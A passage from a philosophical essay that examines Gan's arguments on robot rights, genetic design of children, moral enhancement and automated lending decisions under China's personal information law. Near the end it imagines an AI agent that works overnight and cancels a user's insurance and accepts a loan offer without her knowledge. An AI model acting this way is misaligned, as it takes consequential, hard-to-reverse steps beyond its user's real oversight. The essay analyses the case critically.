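The reply has a drawback. It makes the agency of groups depend entirely on the freedom of their human members, so the case against machines again rests on the claim that machines are not free. The company example is less of a problem for Gan's position on rights, because he does not say that a company has dignity. A machine that qualified as an agent in the way a company does would therefore be accountable for its duties, but would have no claim to concern for its own sake.

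### A person partly made of machinery

The liberals in Gan's article think human nature consists in people's ability to change themselves and go beyond their natural limits, not in a particular kind of body. They expect people to become more varied physically as well as culturally. Gan cites the Renaissance philosopher Pico della Mirandola, who held that human beings are by nature undetermined. The only restriction is that a change must not damage the mental potential and autonomy that make up a person's dignity.

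On this view, a woman with an artificial leg and a cochlear implant is clearly still a person. Suppose surgeons later replace a damaged part of her brain with an electronic device, and then other parts over the years, until no living brain tissue is left. Throughout, she keeps her memories, argues with her children and changes her mind about where to live. Surgeons can't do this today, but the case is a fair test of a theory that puts so little weight on the natural body. She never loses what Gan values, so he should say that she still has her dignity and her rights.

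Suppose that an engineer builds a second system with exactly the same organisation, which also argues and changes its mind. The difference between them is that the woman was born and the other system was not. Gan could say that birth matters, but this comes close to Habermas's appeal to an unmanipulated beginning, which Gan rejects. He also condemns parents who design their children's characters, but for what they do to a person. He never suggests that a designed child is less than a person.

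Gan would do better to doubt the first half of the story. Perhaps electronic parts could copy what the woman says and does while her experience and her power of choice faded away. Nobody knows whether that would happen. If it would, the woman has gradually ceased to exist, and the engineer's machine was never a person. If it would not, Gan has no good reason to refuse the machine the dignity he grants the woman. Either way, the question is whether a machine can have a mind and choose freely, and what it is made of matters only if it affects the answer.

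### The case for widening moral concern

Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza reach a similar point more directly in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015). They argue that if one being deserves less moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between the two must explain it. Some possible AIs would not differ from human beings in any relevant respect, so they would deserve similar consideration. Schwitzgebel and Garza leave open which differences are relevant. If a reader counts free will as one, the argument covers only AIs that have it.

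Gan's best reply is to do exactly this and add that no known machine chooses freely. This is a good reply about present machines, but it accepts the argument about possible ones. The answer to "How could robots possibly have rights?" would then be that they could become able to choose. Gan could avoid this by saying that human beings have dignity simply because they are human, but he would then be treating species membership as a moral standard, after arguing at length that biological facts do not set moral standards.

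Schwitzgebel and Garza also conclude that we would probably owe more to an AI with human-like abilities and feelings than to a human stranger, because we would be responsible for its existence and much of its character, somewhat as parents are for a child. This conflicts with the ranking Gan finds in public morality, which puts humans before animals. He does not include machines in this ranking, but they would presumably come last. If a fire threatened a visitor and a care robot, he would save the visitor.

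That is surely right for any robot now on sale, because losing it is only a loss of property. The ranking is less convincing for the AI that Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine, which can feel joy and suffer as we do. Putting the visitor before such an AI would be partiality towards our own kind. That may be excusable in an emergency, but it could not justify denying the AI every right.

Yang places robots in a long history in which people extended moral concern from the family to the clan, then to all human beings, and then to animals and the natural world. He recalls the American conservationist Aldo Leopold's remarks on Odysseus, who came home from war and hanged a dozen slave women. Nobody blamed him, because the women were property. Robots are property too, so today's confidence about them might one day look just as bad. But those women could suffer and make plans, as anyone who spoke to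 them could have known. The history is a reason to look carefully for such capacities in machines, but it does not show that machines have them. Yang himself says that the robots with full moral status will be future robots more advanced than Ava, the humanlike robot in the film *Ex Machina*.

Gan has other arguments that apply to simpler machines. Kant thought that a man should look after an old dog that had served him well, and Yang infers that a robot which serves us better and has good manners deserves no less. Gan replies that the dog matters because neglect makes it suffer. If service were the reason, we would also owe something to an old washing machine.

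Yang also argues that using sex robots without their consent would teach people to ignore consent in general. The danger may be real, but a machine that says yes because its manufacturer made it do so has not consented. The argument gives reasons to protect the user's future partners, who are the people at risk.

The same goes for Yang's worry that people who enjoy abusing robots will get used to abusing one another. Tobias Flattery examines this kind of reasoning in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*. Kant applied it to animals, and it does not require robots to feel anything. Gan could accept it without changing his position, since a duty to behave decently around robots would be a duty to other people. The argument depends on a factual claim about habits, which Yang supports mainly by comparing it with public worry about violent video games.

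Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk agree with Gan's conclusion but think the debate is a mistake. In *Robot Rights?* (2020), they want ethicists to discuss human welfare instead. They also reject the proposal to call robots our slaves, because it first treats the robot as human, and something that was never human can't be dehumanised. In *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (2024), Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale argue that machines are not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights. They draw on phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience, and on theories of the mind that reject a sharp division between mind and body.

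Birhane and colleagues base their argument on embodied life, while Gan bases his on choice. Gan therefore has little reason to care what the woman's electronic brain is made of, but a philosopher who thinks that minds depend on living bodies has reason to doubt that she survived. If their theory of mind is correct, Birhane and colleagues can also deny rights to machines more firmly than Gan can. Gan's argument requires fewer assumptions about how minds work, but it allows that a machine that chooses could have rights.

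### Cruelty to a machine that might suffer

Gan's argument is mainly about free choice, and a being might suffer without being able to choose. The argument therefore does not settle whether an AI model needs protection from cruelty, which the company running it could provide by forbidding customers to mistreat it. To rule out moral status, Gan would have to add that present models feel nothing, or that suffering without autonomy does not count. The second claim would be hard to defend, since it would also apply to newborn babies.

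Gan could still support the ban for the sake of other people, on the grounds that cruelty is a bad habit. But that reason would justify a somewhat different rule. Suppose a man writes a script that sends vicious insults to a model all night while he sleeps, without ever reading the replies. If only human habits matter, he does little wrong after writing the script, even though the model, if it can suffer, would suffer mostly while he is asleep.

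## Human control and decisions made by machines

Gan's known writings include no study of algorithms or of automated decision-making, in which a computer system decides something about a person, such as whether to refuse them a loan or a job, with little or no human judgment. His closest work is *The Hierarchical Structure and Ethical Dimension of Privacy* (隐私的层级结构与伦理向度, 2022), in which he calls privacy an essential precondition of freedom and complains that ethicists have been slow to study it. He divides it into privacy of space, of information and of decision, and he thinks some privacy is absolute and deserves the strongest protection a state can give.

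In the same article, Gan calls for a new basic right to trustworthy and intact information technology systems. The wording resembles a right that Germany's Constitutional Court recognised in 2008, when it limited secret state searches of computers. For Gan, this right and citizens' trust in how the state handles data are signs that a digital state really protects privacy. But a bank could keep an applicant's records secure and still reject her application for a bad reason. His 2025 article on nature and autonomy is more useful for assessing the decision itself, although its examples are genes and drugs.

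### Parents who design a child

Gan worries little about adults who alter their own bodies, but altering a future child is different because nobody can ask the child for consent. John Harris thinks parents have a right to choose a child's sex, skin and hair colour, intelligence and athletic potential. Gan replies that no normal society could accept such disregard for the consequences to the child.

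Gan admits that nobody chooses their own genes. A child conceived in the ordinary way has no more say in her genes than a designed child, but they come from chance rather than another person's plan. Following Habermas, Gan expects a designed child who learns of the plan to feel that someone else controls her, even if she wants the life her parents had in mind. This is his main example of determination by others.

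So far the harm is a feeling, which parents could prevent by keeping the secret. Gan's better point is that the parents followed their own likes and dislikes and left no room for the child's, which remains true even if she never finds out.

Gan then introduces "later consent" (追加认同), a person's agreement, after the fact, to a decision someone else made for her. He thinks only this consent could make designing a child's genes legitimate, and parents cannot count on getting it. They would have to weigh beauty against strength, or character against intelligence, without knowing which the child will value. No set of genes is best for every life, and a woman who approves of the design at twenty may regret it at fifty. A child can rebel against the upbringing her parents chose, but she cannot undo her genes. Gan concludes that parents have no moral grounds for redesigning a child's body or character,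 except to treat disease.

One difficulty is that a design can shape the person who is supposed to judge it. Parents who made a child docile would probably get her approval, and it might last all her life. Gan's second standard, which deals with this better, is whether the child still has an open future, with a wide range of lives to choose from. Docility would narrow that range whatever she said about it later. Gan uses both standards when he sums up, and he does not forbid every alteration. One that helped with almost any plan of life, such as resistance to a common infection, might pass.

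Gan accepts that grown children will depend on other people, provided nobody forces them into a dependence they have no chance of changing. This condition is easy to extend beyond families, because most people depend on banks, employers and public offices whose rules they did not write.

### Making people good

Gan disagrees with parents who might think a good character is a safe choice because no child could reasonably object to it. He argues that a child who can only do good has no moral choice, relying on Kant's idea that freedom means being able to act differently. He does not claim that wrongdoing has any value in itself.

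His more lenient view of adults who choose such treatment for themselves borrows from the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson. They argue that the suffering the treatment prevents can make up for the lost freedom, and that people who always try to do right are no less free than people who sometimes fail.

Gan does not mention that the essay he quotes is about a machine. In it, Savulescu and Persson imagine a computer, the God Machine, that monitors everyone's intentions and changes them when someone is about to commit a grave crime such as murder. By Gan's reasoning, a government may not force people to connect to the machine, but adults may choose to, provided they can later leave. If the machine could remove their wish to disconnect, joining would resemble selling oneself into slavery.

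Gan objects to the God Machine because it changes what people want. This argument gives no reason to object to devices that prevent wrongdoing by restricting only what people can do, such as a car that cannot exceed the speed limit.

Gan also doubts that moral enhancement would work very well. Drugs act on feelings, but he thinks hard cases need careful reasoning about the circumstances. The biological side of altruism mostly favours close relatives. Very generous people are easy to exploit, and an aggressive impulse sometimes helps a person defend a stranger.

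Huang Ge, a philosopher at the Central Party School, considers another method in *Artificial Intelligence Moral Enhancement* (人工智能道德增强, 2022), in which an AI system helps people make moral decisions without changing their bodies. Huang discusses machines that make the decision and machines that only advise, but places most hope in systems that assist people through a relationship with them. Gan's objection to drugs would not apply to a good AI adviser, because it gives people reasons they remain free to ignore.

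### Four conditions on risk

Gan requires that any harm from changes to nature or to the human genome be controllable, reversible, correctable and bearable. He also requires people to weigh the benefits against the harms with unusual moral care, to think about what humanity needs to survive instead of what researchers dream of, and to set limits supported by a social consensus. Gan had published an article on the ethics of risk in 2014 (一种超越责任伦理的风险伦理), but in 2025 he states these conditions in a single sentence and does not define them.

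A harm can be controllable and correctable but still irreversible. A factory that spills a chemical into a river may stop the leak within an hour and repair the faulty valve, but it cannot bring back the fish that the spill killed. Whether the harm is bearable depends on who has to bear it. Gan is writing about humanity as a whole, but a loss that is minor for a country may ruin a family that lives by fishing. His rule against harming others suggests asking the family whether it could bear the loss.

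Gan demands consensus for decisions that affect everyone, but would not require an adult to seek it before changing her own body. One bank's new software would presumably not need national agreement either. If nearly every bank used the same software, however, a single fault could cut thousands of people off from credit at once, and the case for a public decision would be much stronger.

### A refused loan

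Gan does not discuss lending, so applying his tests to it is an inference. Suppose a baker asks a bank for a loan to replace a broken oven. The bank's software compares her records with those of earlier borrowers and rejects her application within seconds, without any employee reading it.

If Gan is right that machines are not moral agents, the managers, not the software, made the decision in the sense that matters for blame. They chose the software, set the score below which it refuses people, and arranged for nobody to check. Li likewise holds that human beings bear full responsibility for AI. Sahlgren and Laitinen, in *What does it mean for AI systems to respect human autonomy?*, distinguish what agents ought to do from how artefacts ought to be. A clock has no duties, but it ought to be accurate, and its maker ought to build it that way. Similarly, a lending program ought to be fair,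 and people have the duty to make it fair.

Still, although people are responsible for the refusal, none of them judged the baker's own case. The managers made a rule for thousands of strangers. A loan officer might have refused her too, but he could have noticed that her only missed payment came in the month when a flood closed her street.

The refusal alone is not determination by others, because the bank has no general duty to lend and she chose to apply. Her position becomes more like that of the designed child if the bank gives no reasons, offers nobody to talk to, and passes the refusal on to other lenders who rely on it. Strangers would then have decided whether she can keep her shop, and she could not change the result.

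Later consent is a poor test of a bank's decision to refuse a loan. It makes sense to ask whether a child later approves of a decision because parents make it on the child's behalf. A bank acts on its own behalf, and an applicant who could never have repaid may still resent a correct refusal. A fairer test is whether she could accept how the bank decided, once she knew the reasons and had a chance to answer them. This test is closer to Gan's procedural consensus than to his argument about children.

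Undoing the refusal depends on how quickly someone acts. Suppose the software has confused her with another woman of the same name who has large debts. If the bank finds the mistake within a week, she buys the oven and has lost little. After three months, the bank can still correct her record and lend her the money, but the shop may have closed, even though the delay cost the bank almost nothing. Gan's conditions therefore favour a quick appeal to somebody who can change the result.

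China's legislators adopted the Personal Information Protection Law on 20 August 2021, ten months after publishing a draft, as the legal scholar Chen Jinghui recounts in *The Unique Value of Privacy* (隐私的价值独特性, 2022). Article 24 requires organisations that use personal information for automated decisions to make the process transparent and the results fair, and it forbids unreasonable differences in prices and other terms. When a decision has a major effect on a person's rights and interests, that person may demand an explanation and refuse a decision made by automated means alone. The article does not define a major effect, but losing a loan on which a business depends would probably count.

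The right to refuse is close to what Gan's idea of determination by others requires, since it gives the baker a chance to reject how the bank treats her. But she has to know about the right and use it. Article 24 sets no deadline for the bank and does not specify what a human reviewer must do, so an employee might glance at the score and confirm it.

Other parts of the law help with some of this. Wang Qinghua, a law professor at Beijing Normal University, lists them in *A Systematic Interpretation of the Right to Personal Information* (个人信息权的体系化解释, 2022). They include rights to consult, copy, correct and delete one's data, and a right to a remedy. Correcting the data would clear up the confusion over names, but it would not reopen a shop that had already closed.

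Article 24 also covers unfair results, which the ideas of later consent and an open future do not identify very well. The bank might explain every refusal and hear every appeal, yet mark down bakers from one district because earlier borrowers there were poor. Gan would have to object on grounds of justice, which he treats as a fairly loose limit when he discusses enhancement. The law addresses the problem more directly by requiring fair results.

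In *The Constitutional Justification of the Right to Personal Information* (个人信息权的宪法(学)证成, 2022), Zhang Xiang, a law professor at Peking University, argues that the law should protect the free development of personality from interference by others, which fits well with Gan's view. Zhang is less interested in giving people control over their data as if they owned it, partly because the practice of informing them and asking for consent is in decline. The baker, for example, ticked a box allowing the bank to analyse her records because she could not apply otherwise, so the tick does not show that she accepted a decision by software alone.

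### Letting a machine decide

The baker might prefer the software because it answers at once, or because she remembers a loan officer who disliked lending to women. Gan has no reason to object, since he lets adults bind themselves as long as they do not destroy their own autonomy. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, distinguish local from global autonomy, roughly the difference between governing oneself in a particular matter and in one's life as a whole. Someone who lets a program manage her savings gives up a little local autonomy, but the time she gains may leave her freer overall.

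Sahlgren and Laitinen hold that willingly deferring to a machine violates a person's autonomy, though other considerations can outweigh the violation, and they want systems to discourage such deference. They also value "meta-autonomy", the ability to decide when to decide. These two aims conflict when someone has thought the matter over and would rather defer. Gan's view of adults who choose moral enhancement suggests that he would respect that person's choice to defer.

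However, people can delegate only decisions that are theirs to make. In the original case, the bank, not the baker, handed the decision to software, and the bank's freedom to do so does not mean that the baker consented.

A machine may also decide better than people do. Suppose the software predicts repayment more accurately than the bank's officers, and so turns away fewer applicants who would have repaid. Making an officer decide every case would then hurt some of the people it was meant to protect. Gan's principles do not require officers to decide every case. If they reviewed cases only on request, the bank would keep most of the gain in accuracy and the baker could still argue her case to a person. Some officers would overturn correct refusals, but a few bad loans would hurt the bank less than losing her shop would hurt the baker.

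Gan would object more strongly if the machine decided what was best for her, for instance that she should give up baking and take a job. Sahlgren and Laitinen call this paternalism, which means deciding on someone's behalf according to one's own view of what is good for them. Success in lending can be measured by whether borrowers repay, but there is no such measure for a life, just as no set of genes is best for every child. Gan makes each person the final judge of what is best for them. Even if she would earn more in a job, she might reasonably not care about the extra money.

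These answers assume that people can see what they are handing over. AI agents now carry out tasks that would take a skilled worker many hours, often without anyone checking each step. Suppose the baker asks one to sort out her finances overnight. It compares lenders, sends her records to six of them, cancels an insurance policy to save money and accepts an offer. She chose the agent freely and could have stopped it at any time, so her position is very different from that of a slave or an addict. But by morning it has made dozens of choices that she had no real chance to refuse because she did not know about them.

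Consenting after an agent has acted does little to help a user. Most people would approve everything rather than spend a day undoing it, so their approval would mainly show how much trouble it is to disagree. Gan's conditions on risk are more useful. The user could let the agent act alone when she can cancel the step afterwards, and make it wait before steps that can't be undone, such as signing a contract or sending out records. But she would have to know in advance which steps matter, and many small steps can add up to a result that is too hard to reverse.

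Gan's limits on autonomy also work best for single acts with drastic results, such as selling oneself into slavery. If the baker hands over her accounts this year, her suppliers next year and her prices the year after, she may end up unable to run the shop without the agent, even though no single decision took away her autonomy. Gan's closest example of this gradual loss is addiction, but he permits smoking and drinking, which also create dependence gradually. If she must always be able to change the relationships she depends on, she should keep enough skill to take the work back. Gan doesn't say how much skill is enough, and she will see less reason to practise the better the agent does the work.
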